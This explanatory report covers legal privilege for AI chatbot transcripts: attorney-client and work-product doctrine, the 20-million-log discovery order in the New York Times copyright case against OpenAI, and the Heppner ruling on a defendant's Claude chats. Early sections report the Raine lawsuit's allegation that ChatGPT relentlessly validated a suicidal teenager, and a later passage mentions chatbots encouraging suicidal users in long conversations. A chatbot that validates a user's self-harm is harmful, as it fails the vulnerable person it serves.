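# Legal Privilege for AI Transcripts, and What It Would Mean for Evaluation and Incident Investigation

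## What legal privilege protects, and what AI transcripts contain

Evidentiary privilege is a legal right to withhold a confidential communication from a court or other proceeding even when it is relevant. The best-known privilege covers what a client tells a lawyer, and many jurisdictions have similar rules for doctors, psychotherapists, clergy and spouses. People now discuss the same subjects with AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The companies that run these systems, called providers here, usually store a transcript of the prompts, the outputs and, for AI agents that carry out tasks for a user, the agent's actions. American law gives these conversations no general privilege of their own. Since 2025, lawyers, judges and AI companies have argued about whether it should, and how much such a privilege would hinder people who investigate harm involving AI systems.

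Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, confided in ChatGPT for months before he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, and one of their lawyers told PolitiFact that the chatbot had "relentlessly validated" what Adam wrote. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit quoted selected passages that needed more context, and that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so the judge and the parties can read them but the public cannot. Both accounts could be accurate, and weighing them requires reading the full conversations.

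The court needs those conversations to decide whether OpenAI is responsible for the death. A regulator would read them to learn whether the same failure recurs among other users. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced coordinated suits against the company on October 14, 2026. A safety researcher would look for the point where the safeguards stopped working in a long exchange, and would try the same prompts on a newer model. Adam probably expected that none of these people would see what he wrote.

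### Attorney-client privilege

Attorney-client privilege, the oldest common-law privilege for confidential communications, has three elements. The communication must be between a client and his or her lawyer, the two must intend to keep it confidential and in fact do so, and its purpose must be to obtain or provide legal advice. Rakoff (2026) listed these elements in *United States v. Heppner*, a ruling on a criminal defendant's conversations with Claude. Jed Rakoff is a federal trial judge in Manhattan, so his ruling of February 17, 2026 does not bind other judges, but it restates settled law on this point.

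These elements exclude many communications. A conversation with a friend about a legal problem is not privileged because the friend is not a lawyer, although courts do extend the privilege to people who help a lawyer advise, such as an accountant the lawyer brings in to interpret the client's books. A conversation with a lawyer in a crowded elevator is not privileged because it is not confidential. An executive who asks the company's lawyer whether a product will sell is seeking business advice, which the privilege does not cover. Giving an existing document to a lawyer does not make it privileged either. If an opponent could have demanded it from the client, the opponent can still demand it from the lawyer.

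The privilege exists because lawyers need a full account of the facts to give sound advice, and clients who fear disclosure will leave out the worst of them. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), which binds all federal courts on federal privilege law, the U.S. Supreme Court described the aim as "full and frank communication". It added that lawyer and client must be able to predict whether the privilege will cover their discussions, because an uncertain privilege is "little better than no privilege at all". The opinion also quotes Federal Rule of Evidence 501, which lets federal judges develop privileges "in light of reason and experience", including new ones. Judges have used that power sparingly. Every privilege removes relevant evidence from a case, so courts construe attorney-client privilege narrowly, as Rakoff noted.

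Privilege protects communications, not the underlying facts. Upjohn, a drug company, suspected that a foreign subsidiary had bribed officials, and its lawyers sent questionnaires to managers and interviewed employees. The tax authorities demanded the questionnaires and interview notes. The Supreme Court held that privilege covered what employees had told the company's lawyers, but investigators could still ask those employees the same questions. Similarly, a driver may refuse to reveal what she told her lawyer about a collision, but having told her lawyer what color the traffic light was does not entitle her to refuse to answer that question under oath.

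Litigants sometimes push this distinction too far. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a former deputy sheriff in Colorado who relied on the distinction to demand the notes of the county lawyer who had investigated her complaint. She can seek the facts in such notes by other means, but she is not entitled to the notes themselves.

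The distinction between facts and communications is hard to apply to AI transcripts. In a suit over a chatbot's behavior, the conversation is the event in dispute and the chatbot's output is the alleged defect, so a privilege over the conversation would shield the facts along with the communication. The tax authorities could question Upjohn's managers directly, but a chatbot often gives a different answer to the same prompt, and the provider may have replaced the model since the conversation took place. The stored transcript may therefore be the only record of what happened.

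The privilege also has a large exception for crime and fraud. It covers a client who tells a lawyer about a past robbery, but not one who wants the lawyer's help to hide the proceeds, even if the lawyer knew nothing of the plan. In *United States v. Zolin* (1989), the Supreme Court set a rule to stop opponents from opening files with a bare accusation. A judge may privately read the disputed material only after the party seeking it has offered facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe, in good faith, that the reading may reveal evidence that the exception applies.

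If legislators copied the exception into a privilege for chatbot conversations, many transcripts in which a user asks for help with a planned attack or a fraud would lose protection. The exception would do little in a case like Adam Raine's, where the user planned no crime and the dispute is about how the system behaved.

### Work product and waiver

Work product is a separate protection. Rule 26(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies it to documents and tangible things that a party or its representative prepares in anticipation of litigation or for trial. It does not cover ordinary business records, even if they later matter in court.

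The protection is weaker than privilege because an opponent can overcome it by showing a substantial need for the material and that it cannot get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. The usual example is a statement from a witness who has since died. Even then, the judge must guard against disclosure of a lawyer's mental impressions, conclusions, opinions and legal theories. In *Upjohn*, a magistrate thought the government had shown enough need to get the lawyers' interview notes. The Supreme Court held that he had applied the wrong standard, because such notes reveal the lawyers' thinking.

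Judges disagree about whether a person's own chatbot sessions can be work product when no lawyer asked for them. Rule 26(b)(3) covers material prepared by a party as well as by the party's representative, which favors the user in civil cases. In a criminal case, Judge Rakoff limited the doctrine to material prepared by lawyers or their agents.

Both protections can be waived, usually when someone discloses the material to an outsider. Attorney-client privilege belongs to the client, who alone may give it up. *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Privacy, and Privilege*, a June 2026 task force report by the New York City Bar Association, explains how the effects of disclosure differ. Disclosure to any third party can end attorney-client privilege, and the loss can spread to other communications on the same subject. Work product generally keeps its protection unless the disclosure goes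 to an adversary or is likely to reach one. A litigant who shows a neighbor her lawyer's letter has probably waived the privilege in it, but showing the neighbor her own trial notes probably does not waive work product protection.

For chatbot users, privilege then depends largely on whether typing something into a provider's system counts as telling a third party. The Bar Association thinks that it generally should not, and compares chatbots to webmail and cloud storage, which lawyers use every day without waiving privilege. It adds that a model trained on a user's conversation is very unlikely to reproduce a unique passage from it for somebody else, which removes one argument for waiver. But the provider's log of the conversation remains on its servers, where a subpoena can reach it, and the Bar Association concedes that many disputes will concern "the retained chat log, not the trained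 model".

These rules already affect how a provider can investigate its own failures. If the company's lawyers direct an inquiry into an incident, their interview notes and conclusions will probably be privileged or count as work product, but the logs they examined will not, because the company made those in the ordinary course of business. An outside investigator may therefore get the logs without the lawyers' analysis and have to interpret them from scratch.

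### Protections that resemble privilege

A provider's promise of confidentiality is a contract term or a public statement. If the provider breaks it, the user may have a claim, but a court can order disclosure despite the promise. Users may also expect more confidentiality than the provider promised. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI misled them and that people at outside companies review conversations without users' consent. These promises can indirectly affect privilege, because privilege requires confidentiality. Rakoff relied on Anthropic's privacy policy when he found that Heppner could not reasonably have expected his chats to stay confidential.

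Under a protective order, the opponent gets the material, but the judge limits what the opponent may do with it. In *Morgan v. V2X*, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado amended such an order in March 2026 to address AI tools. The amended order, which applies only to that lawsuit, bars both sides from putting confidential material into an AI tool unless the provider's contract prohibits training on the material, limits its disclosure to what the service requires, and lets the customer have it deleted.

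Sealing keeps a filed document out of the public court record while the judge and the parties continue to use it, and a judge can lift the seal. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (December 5, 2026) reported that a California judge had ordered publication of the chats in lawsuits that victims, their families and the government of British Columbia had brought against OpenAI over a mass shooting. Such an order determines whether people outside the case may read the conversations. A privilege, if one had applied, could have kept them from the plaintiffs as well.

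Privilege keeps material out of both discovery and trial, while inadmissibility only limits what a judge or jury may consider as evidence. In discovery, when each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant records, a party can obtain a transcript that would be inadmissible at trial, perhaps because it is hearsay or would prejudice a jury more than inform it. That transcript can still lead a lawyer to a witness or help a regulator spot a pattern.

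The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits only government searches. It ordinarily requires a warrant based on probable cause, and police with a valid warrant may read what it covers. Privilege can still protect documents seized under a warrant. In *Heppner*, agents seized the defendant's Claude documents under a warrant that his lawyers did not challenge, but the prosecutors agreed to set the documents aside unread until the judge had ruled on privilege.

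Courts have not settled how far the Fourth Amendment protects chats stored on a provider's servers. Under the third-party doctrine, which dates from the 1970s, people lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to a business, such as a bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026) found no federal decision on whether the doctrine applies to chatbot histories. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Chatrie v. United States* that the police conduct a search when they obtain a phone user's location history from Google, even though Google stores the data.

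NACDL's *Chatrie v. United States*, an advisory from the American association of criminal defense lawyers, argues that the same reasoning should protect AI prompts, which in its view do not differ materially from search queries. The association litigated the case, and the Court ruled only on location data, so this argument is for future cases and is not yet law. A statute may provide protection sooner. Stanford CIS (2026) argues that the Stored Communications Act, which limits when certain service providers may disclose users' stored communications, already requires a warrant for both prompts and responses.

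### The records at stake

Most of the public debate concerns consumer chats. Providers keep several other kinds of record, and the case for secrecy is different for each.

| Record | Who stores it | Who might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | The provider, and often the user's own phone or computer | Opposing parties, police, bereaved families, regulators, researchers |
| Agent action logs | The provider, the business that deploys the agent, and the services on which it acts | Incident investigators, owners of affected systems, insurers |
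| Written model reasoning | Usually the provider | Safety researchers, regulators, plaintiffs in product cases |
| Evaluation transcripts | The provider or an outside testing organization | Regulators, researchers, plaintiffs who want to show what the provider knew |
| Notes on flagged accounts | The provider | Police, victims and their families, regulators |

Consumer chats come closest to the conversations that existing privileges cover. How long a company keeps a transcript depends on the product. According to the Bar Association, Anthropic may keep the conversations of consumers who do not opt out of training for up to five years. It typically keeps those of API customers for seven days, and a business can arrange for its inputs to be discarded at once. Courts can override these schedules, as one did in May 2025 when it ordered OpenAI to preserve logs it would otherwise have deleted.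 A company with good legal advice can thus avoid creating much of a record, so an AI privilege would matter most to people who use the consumer products on their default settings.

A transcript can also identify its author. The Congressional Research Service describes a federal child exploitation investigation in which the suspect, known only by a username, told an undercover agent that he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. In September 2025, authorities obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to find the account behind that prompt.

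Agent action logs record what an agent did, including the files it opened, the messages it sent, and the commands it ran. Little of this resembles a confidential conversation between two people. But an agent with access to a mailbox can copy privileged letters into its log, so an investigator who asks for the log of a damaging action may also receive private correspondence unrelated to the incident. The agent can also send privileged letters to an outsider while carrying out an unrelated instruction. The Bar Association treats this as a real disclosure, subject to the ordinary waiver rules.

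Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and providers often show the user only a summary of it. Investigators value this reasoning as a clue to why a system acted as it did, though it may not match the computation that produced the answer. A privilege meant to encourage people to speak freely does not clearly cover text that the user did not write and may never have seen. But the reasoning can repeat what the user confided, sometimes at length, so a rule that protected the chat but released the reasoning would do little to keep those confidences private.

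Evaluation transcripts come from tests in which the provider's staff, an outside evaluator or another AI system plays the user, so no member of the public confides anything in them. Providers' reasons for keeping them secret are commercial value, security, and the risk that publication will spoil the test for later models. Trade-secret law and protective orders already deal with such concerns. Work-product protection could apply if a lawyer commissioned a test for a particular lawsuit, but routine safety testing would be hard to describe that way.

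A provider's notes on flagged accounts are its own writing about a user. OpenAI uses software to detect conversations that may involve dangerous behavior, and staff can review them, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). If the reviewers find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company may contact the police. It did so in the case of Darren Zhou, a Florida user who had repeatedly described plans to harm a former girlfriend. The police arrested him in May 2026, and in August he pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation. When the company does not call the police, its notes would be the best evidence of what its staff knew and when. A privilege that covered only what passes between user and chatbot would not protect these notes, unless they quoted the chat.

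### How often chats become evidence

In August 2026 *The Washington Post* reviewed public court records and found 12 cases in the previous two years that cited chatbot conversations. That is a small number compared with the more than 800 million people who, by an estimate that Rakoff quoted, use one leading AI platform every week. TechSpot, which summarized the review, noted that the true number of cases is probably higher, because much of the evidence that investigators and litigants collect never becomes public.

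OpenAI reported disclosing data from more than 80 accounts to governments and police in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. These figures understate police access to AI conversations, since the police often find them on a suspect's phone and never approach the provider. In one vandalism case that the Congressional Research Service describes, the suspect handed over his passcode, and the police found that he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields. A privilege that bound only providers would not have protected him.

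One of the civil cases shows what people fear from the present rules. A teenager identified in court records as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube in 2023, alleging that their platforms had contributed to his social media addiction and poor mental health. The companies' lawyers obtained his conversations with ChatGPT. In one from October 2024, he had asked the chatbot to explain a remark by his father about a million-dollar settlement and whether it would make him happy. He later settled with three of the companies and dropped his claim against Meta. His lawyer said the messages had not affected the outcome.

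A privilege held by the user might have kept that question from the defense, though courts often find that plaintiffs who sue over their mental health have made it an issue in the case and so waived privileges that cover it. The privilege would not necessarily have obstructed Adam Raine's parents, if the law let them waive it on their son's behalf. It would most disadvantage people injured by a user, because they need the transcript but cannot waive the privilege.

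## The OpenAI copyright case: 20 million conversations of people who were not parties

Most lawsuits that seek chat histories seek those of someone involved in the dispute, such as R.K.C., who sued the social media companies. But in a copyright case against OpenAI, a federal court in Manhattan ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations of people who were neither parties nor witnesses. No privilege covered these chats as such, so the judges weighed the users' privacy against the plaintiffs' need for evidence and sided with the plaintiffs.

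*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023, alleging that they had used its articles without permission to build ChatGPT. The case is now one of 16 lawsuits by news publishers and authors grouped together in the Southern District of New York (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). Judge Sidney Stein presides, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles the disputes over evidence. OpenAI's main defense is fair use, which permits some copying without a license and depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the original. The stored ChatGPT conversations, which the court calls "output logs" although they include the prompts, could help prove infringement or test that defense.

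### The preservation order

Parties to a lawsuit must keep evidence that may be relevant. In January 2025 the publishers complained that OpenAI was still deleting conversations. Wang at first refused to order "wholesale preservation" and asked whether OpenAI could set aside the chats that users wanted deleted, or anonymize them. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and the many privacy laws that provide for deletion, and by May it still had not said whether it would keep the data without an order. Wang's *Order* of May 13, 2025 directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user or a privacy law required the deletion.

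OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that the deleted chats would add nothing to the tens of billions it had kept. Her *Order* of May 16, 2025 rejected the request and repeated a hypothetical from the January hearing, in which a user finds a way to read *Times* articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit, and asks OpenAI to delete everything. If such users delete their chats more often than others do, the surviving chats understate the infringement, and a larger sample of them will not correct the error. Wang did not know whether this had happened on any scale, and she asked the parties to propose a way to check whether the deleted chats differed from the rest.

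Judge Stein upheld her order on June 26. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

OpenAI normally removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days. While the order was in force, it had to keep deleted chats, as well as chats from the "temporary" mode that users choose so that nothing is saved. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most business customers using its API. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or customers whose contracts prevent OpenAI from storing anything, so large organizations kept the deletion terms they had negotiated.

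OpenAI stored the extra data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. At a hearing on May 27, Wang told the company that the order was "not forever" and that the data would not become public, according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the order by calling for an AI privilege.

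OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement that it and the publishers filed with the court on October 9. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still requires OpenAI to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also keep preserving chats from accounts linked to a list of website domains that the publishers chose, wherever the users are. OpenAI describes what it still holds as limited data from April to September 2025. It may therefore still have a chat that a consumer in Chicago deleted that June.

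### From 1.4 billion logs to 20 million

The publishers also wanted to read the conversations OpenAI had kept. *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI's own running account of the case, says the *Times* demanded 1.4 billion of them in May 2025. In July the plaintiffs asked the court for 120 million. OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million, which it said was "surely more than enough", and the plaintiffs accepted while reserving the right to ask for more.

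The sample covers December 2022 to November 2024. It leaves out temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats, according to *Special Edition* (2025), a briefing on the dispute by the law firm Anderson Kill. If "tens of billions" of stored conversations means at least 20 billion, OpenAI agreed to produce at most one in a thousand.

The plaintiffs hoped to find chats in which ChatGPT repeated an article nearly word for word, which would be direct evidence of infringement. The publishers also looked for answers that removed their copyright notices or credited them with things they had not written. To answer OpenAI's fair use defense, they needed to know what ChatGPT does in general, because a chatbot that summarizes the day's news may take readers from a newspaper without quoting it.

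OpenAI spent about two and a half months running the sample through software that removes names and other identifying details. Then, in October 2025, it proposed to search the 20 million logs itself and hand over only the ones that involved the plaintiffs' works. OpenAI's letter to Wang of November 14, 2025 describes the method as "n-gram matching" combined with other searches. The matching software would divide each article into overlapping runs of *n* consecutive words, called n-grams, and look for the same runs in ChatGPT's answers. This finds copied passages well, but it can miss a paraphrase, and it provides no information about the millions of chats in which ChatGPT did something else.

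The next day, the plaintiffs asked the court to compel production of the whole sample, and Wang's *Order* of November 7, 2025 granted the request. She wrote that OpenAI had not explained why removing identifying details and the protective order already in force would fail to protect its users. She also cited a California case in which a judge had ordered Anthropic, which music publishers had sued, to produce a full sample of five million records. OpenAI objected that the case set no precedent for an unwilling company, because Anthropic had been willing to produce the records.

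OpenAI's objection of November 24, 2025 estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 conversations, might be relevant. By that estimate, OpenAI would have to expose more than 16,000 private chats for each one that might be relevant. On December 2, Wang refused to reconsider. She accepted that users' privacy interests were "sincere" but held that conversations with no copied text could still bear on fair use. The authors, who are suing as a class, obtained the same logs through a separate order. OpenAI's memorandum of December 10, 2025 also objects to that order.

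### How the court weighed privacy

Judge Stein affirmed Wang's orders on January 5, 2026. In federal discovery, a party may obtain material that is not privileged, is relevant to a claim or defense, and is proportional to the needs of the case. Stein agreed with Wang that the whole sample was relevant because of OpenAI's defense. For proportionality, he relied on three protections: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order.

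OpenAI had argued that the court should choose the method that intruded least on users. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Stein found that the company had cited no legal authority for such a rule, or for its claim that Wang had to explain why she rejected its search proposal. OpenAI relied mostly on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 appeals court decision about wiretapped phone calls in an insider trading case. Stein found that case different because investigators had recorded the calls secretly and perhaps illegally, whereas ChatGPT users "voluntarily submitted their communications" to a company that was entitled to keep them.

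The ruling has limited force as precedent. A district judge overturns a magistrate judge's discovery order only if it is clearly erroneous or contrary to law, so Stein did not have to decide whether he would have struck the same balance. Other judges need not follow either decision, though Judge Rakoff cited the January ruling six weeks later in *Heppner*.

Stein's point about voluntary disclosure answers the comparison with wiretaps, but it is weaker as a description of what users agreed to. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash has chosen to tell OpenAI, not a newspaper's lawyers. Discovery doesn't require users' consent, just as a bank's customers don't have to consent to a subpoena for their statements. But if voluntary disclosure to a provider settled how much privacy a user has, almost nothing that people type into an online service would count as private. In *Chatrie*, almost six months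 after Stein's ruling, the Supreme Court declined to treat voluntary disclosure as decisive for location data that the police obtain from a provider.

Neither the preservation order nor the November production order required OpenAI to notify users. OpenAI wrote about the dispute on its website, and newspapers covered it, but the sample ends in November 2024, before the publishers had raised the deletions in court, so no user could have known about the order when writing the chats in it. Jason Bramble, the president of Spark Innovations, asked to intervene against the preservation order in May 2025, according to Law360's *OpenAI: ChatGPT Output Preservation 'Unprecedented' Privacy Violation*. Most users had no practical way to do the same, and would not have known whether their own chats were among the 20 million.

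OpenAI spoke for the users, but its interests differed from theirs. It had itself proposed the sample of 20 million. Its later search proposal would have exposed far fewer conversations, but would also have let OpenAI decide which evidence the plaintiffs saw. A court that wanted to hear from users could have invited a privacy organization to file a brief, or appointed a neutral expert to test the de-identification before the handover. Either would have cost much less than notifying millions of people. The objection about notice is therefore a good reason to improve the procedure, but a weaker reason to withhold the logs altogether, because each user faced a small risk and the plaintiffs had no other way to check OpenAI's account of its own product.

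### What happened to the logs

OpenAI says it complied with the order. The plaintiffs can search the logs under access controls but cannot copy or print material that is not directly relevant to the case (Belanger, 2026, *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*). Microsoft, the other defendant, agreed to share 8.1 million logs from its Copilot chatbot, according to the same article.

On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two further "reservoirs" of 78 million and 10 million logs, and told the parties to agree on how to de-identify them (order quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026, a blog on AI copyright cases). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that OpenAI had discovered these 88 million conversations only recently. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI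 President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), they date from before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, which makes them better evidence of what the unfiltered model did.

The publishers also want the court to sanction OpenAI over chats that no longer exist. In filings that Belanger describes, they allege that OpenAI destroyed about a third of all user conversation data in the month after the *Times* sued, while keeping the chats from accounts the publishers had used to test ChatGPT. In March, Wang put off a decision on sanctions. In July, the publishers filed a motion that also accused OpenAI of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their work, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

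Both sides have asked Stein to decide the main questions without a trial. In an October 23, 2026 brief, OpenAI said its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million chats (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). The parties were still waiting for a ruling in early November (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

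### What a de-identified sample can reveal

The 24 outputs show why the size of the sample matters. OpenAI had earlier based its sampling proposals on Cochran's formula, a standard way to calculate how many cases a survey needs:

*n* = *z*² *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

Here *p* is the expected share of cases with some feature, *e* is the acceptable margin of error, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The formula gives a sample of 9,604 conversations for estimating a share near one half to within one percentage point. That would be enough to estimate how many people use ChatGPT for schoolwork. But 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million conversations is one in about 830,000, so a sample of 9,604 would have roughly a 99% chance of containing none. With 20 million logs, an analyst can put the rate at between 0.8 and 1.8 per million, if chance is the only source of error. At the central estimate of 1.2 per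 million, 20 billion stored conversations would contain about 24,000 such outputs.

The estimate probably has sources of error besides chance. The sample omits deleted and temporary chats, where the publishers think infringement was most common, and the count comes from an expert OpenAI hired. The plaintiffs can check the count because they have the same 20 million logs, and they can also search for near-copies and paraphrases. OpenAI's narrower production would have given them only the suspicious chats, and they need the rest as well to calculate a rate.

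Safety researchers face the same problem. Many of the failures they study are rare, such as a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user after a long conversation, and a provider's own figures are hard to evaluate without the underlying data. A large de-identified sample would let an outsider estimate how often a failure occurs and whether it became rarer with a new model. The sample would be much less useful for investigating a single incident, because it probably wouldn't include that conversation, and if it did, the investigator could not identify the user or ask what happened next. Researchers cannot use the copyright logs for either purpose, because the logs are available only for the litigation.

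De-identification software looks for details such as names, addresses and account numbers, but it has more trouble detecting when a story identifies someone. A neighbor may recognize a user who describes a custody dispute, an unusual job and a recent accident in a small town, even after the software has removed every name. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a critical commentary on the November order, argues that anonymization cannot keep such logs private. The protective order reduces the danger, because the lawyers and experts who see the logs have no obvious reason to look for anyone and could be punished for doing so. Publishing the same logs online would be much riskier.

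Heavier redaction also damages the evidence. Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs* reports the publishers' complaint that OpenAI had applied billions of redactions, which hid the names of news outlets and reporters and made the logs harder to search. If that figure is right, the software made at least 100 redactions per conversation on average. Software that removes names treats a reporter's byline like a user's name, and bylines were part of what the plaintiffs had to find.

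### Reviewing 20 million logs for privilege

Wang's November order does not mention privilege. Some of the 20 million conversations must have come from lawyers working on a case or clients preparing to meet with their lawyer, but nobody had to look for those chats before the handover. Under an AI privilege, someone would first have to decide which logs were privileged. Judges weigh privacy against the need for evidence, but privileged material is exempt from discovery without any such weighing.

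An earlier ruling in the same litigation suggests how long this would take. OpenAI had asked for the *Times*'s records of its use of generative AI, and Wang refused. According to *Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026), an article for the Clark County Bar Association in Nevada, the court estimated that checking the newspaper's more than 80,000 entries would take over 1,300 hours, and that looking for privileged material would cost more than $1 million. Wang found the entries irrelevant to the central issue and held that producing them would have been disproportionate even if they had been relevant.

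These figures work out to about one minute per entry and about $770 per hour. The table below applies that hourly cost to 20 million logs, assuming a reviewer works 2,000 hours a year.

| Assumed reading time per log | Total hours | Years of work for one reviewer | Cost at $770 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 56,000 | 28 | $43 million |
| 1 minute | 333,000 | 167 | $257 million |
| 5 minutes | 1.67 million | 833 | $1.28 billion |

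One minute is a reasonable assumption for short exchanges but too little for long ones. Using contract reviewers at an assumed $50 an hour would reduce the middle row to about $17 million. The 88 million logs from March 2026 would add nearly 1.5 million hours at one minute each. A judge who thought $1 million too much for the *Times* to spend on its own privilege might well refuse to order a review on this scale, and the plaintiffs would then get nothing.

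Software could do most of the review. If a program flagged 1% of the logs for a person to read, 200,000 would remain, which would take about 3,300 hours and cost $2.6 million at the higher rate. But a transcript often does not show whether it is privileged. Attorney-client privilege can depend on whether a lawyer asked the user to consult the chatbot, which perhaps only the user or the lawyer knows. De-identification makes privilege harder to recognize because it removes the lawyer's name. OpenAI would have to check for privilege before removing names, so its staff or contractors would read conversations they might otherwise never have opened.

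A judge can avoid some of this burden by ordering, under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(d), that disclosure in the case does not waive privilege. OpenAI could then produce the logs first and take back any privileged ones found later. The order would protect users from having those chats used against them elsewhere, but strangers could still read them.

A privilege for all consumer chats would make the review unnecessary, because every log would be privileged unless the user gave permission. OpenAI would have to write to users and ask for it. If 1% agreed, the plaintiffs would still have 200,000 conversations, but few would come from people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall. The sample would have the bias that Wang worried about in May 2025, when she ordered OpenAI to stop deleting chats.

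## United States v. Heppner: a defendant's conversations with Claude

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive charged with fraud in the same court as the copyright case, claimed privilege over 31 documents that recorded his exchanges with Claude. Nobody in the copyright case had asked for a particular chat to be treated as privileged. Rakoff ruled against Heppner from the bench on February 10, 2026, and explained why in an opinion a week later. He knew of no earlier American case on the question.

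Heppner had chaired GWG Holdings, which sold bonds to retail investors and went bankrupt in 2022. Prosecutors accused him of defrauding its investors of more than $150 million through undisclosed dealings with companies he controlled. In 2025 he received a grand jury subpoena, and his lawyers' talks with the government made clear that he was the target of the investigation. He then used Claude to write reports on the charges he expected and the defenses he might raise. FBI agents found the reports when they searched his home in November 2025.

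Heppner's lawyers argued that the reports were privileged because he had typed in information he had learned from counsel, had written the reports in order to talk to counsel, and had later given counsel the contents. But they conceded that they had not told him to use Claude, which weakened nearly every argument they made.

### The three elements of privilege

Rakoff found that the documents lacked at least two of the three elements of attorney-client privilege, and perhaps all three. Claude is not a lawyer, so the communications were not between a client and a lawyer, which he considered enough to defeat the claim. He added that recognized privileges depend on "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes the client duties and can be disciplined for breaking them. He borrowed this point from Ira Robbins, a law professor who opposes a new privilege for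 AI.

The communications were not confidential either. Rakoff relied on the February 19, 2025 version of Anthropic's privacy policy. He wrote that under this policy, Anthropic collected users' inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training, and reserved the right to disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Anthropic could also disclose personal data in connection with a legal dispute, even without a subpoena. Rakoff also cited Judge Stein's January ruling in the copyright case.

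Rakoff thought the third element, the purpose of obtaining legal advice, was "perhaps" a closer call. Since no lawyer had sent Heppner to Claude, Rakoff asked whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and noted that Claude disclaims giving any. When the prosecutors asked about this, Claude responded that it was not a lawyer and that they should consult one. That later response is weak evidence of what Heppner wanted, since he asked Claude for an analysis of his defenses and evidently got one. This makes little difference to the result, though, because a person who seeks legal advice from a non-lawyer has no privilege anyway.

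Heppner later gave the reports to his lawyers, but Rakoff wrote that sharing an unprivileged communication with counsel does not "alchemically" make it privileged.

In a footnote, Rakoff wrote that even if the information from Heppner's lawyers had been privileged, Heppner waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. This could have wider effects than the main holding, because such a waiver can extend to other communications on the same subject. Rakoff did not decide whether prosecutors could demand anything from the lawyers.

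The law professors Roth and Wexler, in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, illustrate the distinction with a bank robber who confesses to his lawyer and then writes in his diary that he robbed the bank and told his lawyer so. The police may read the diary if they find it in a search, but it does not entitle them to question the lawyer. In their view, a chat that repeats a privileged conversation may be open to investigators while the original conversation stays protected. Rakoff's footnote gives the client less protection, because it treats typing the information into Claude like telling it to any other outsider.

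### Work product and a lawyer's direction

Work-product protection does not require a communication with a lawyer, so it might have suited the reports better. Rakoff assumed that Heppner had prepared them in anticipation of litigation but still denied protection, because he understood the doctrine as protecting lawyers' thinking. Heppner's lawyers had not prepared or requested the reports, and they conceded that the reports did not "reflect" their strategy at the time, although they did "affect" it later.

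Heppner cited *Shih v. Petal Card*, a 2021 decision in which a magistrate judge of the same court protected a plaintiff's own litigation material without requiring proof that a lawyer had directed the work. Rakoff was not bound by that decision and disagreed with it.

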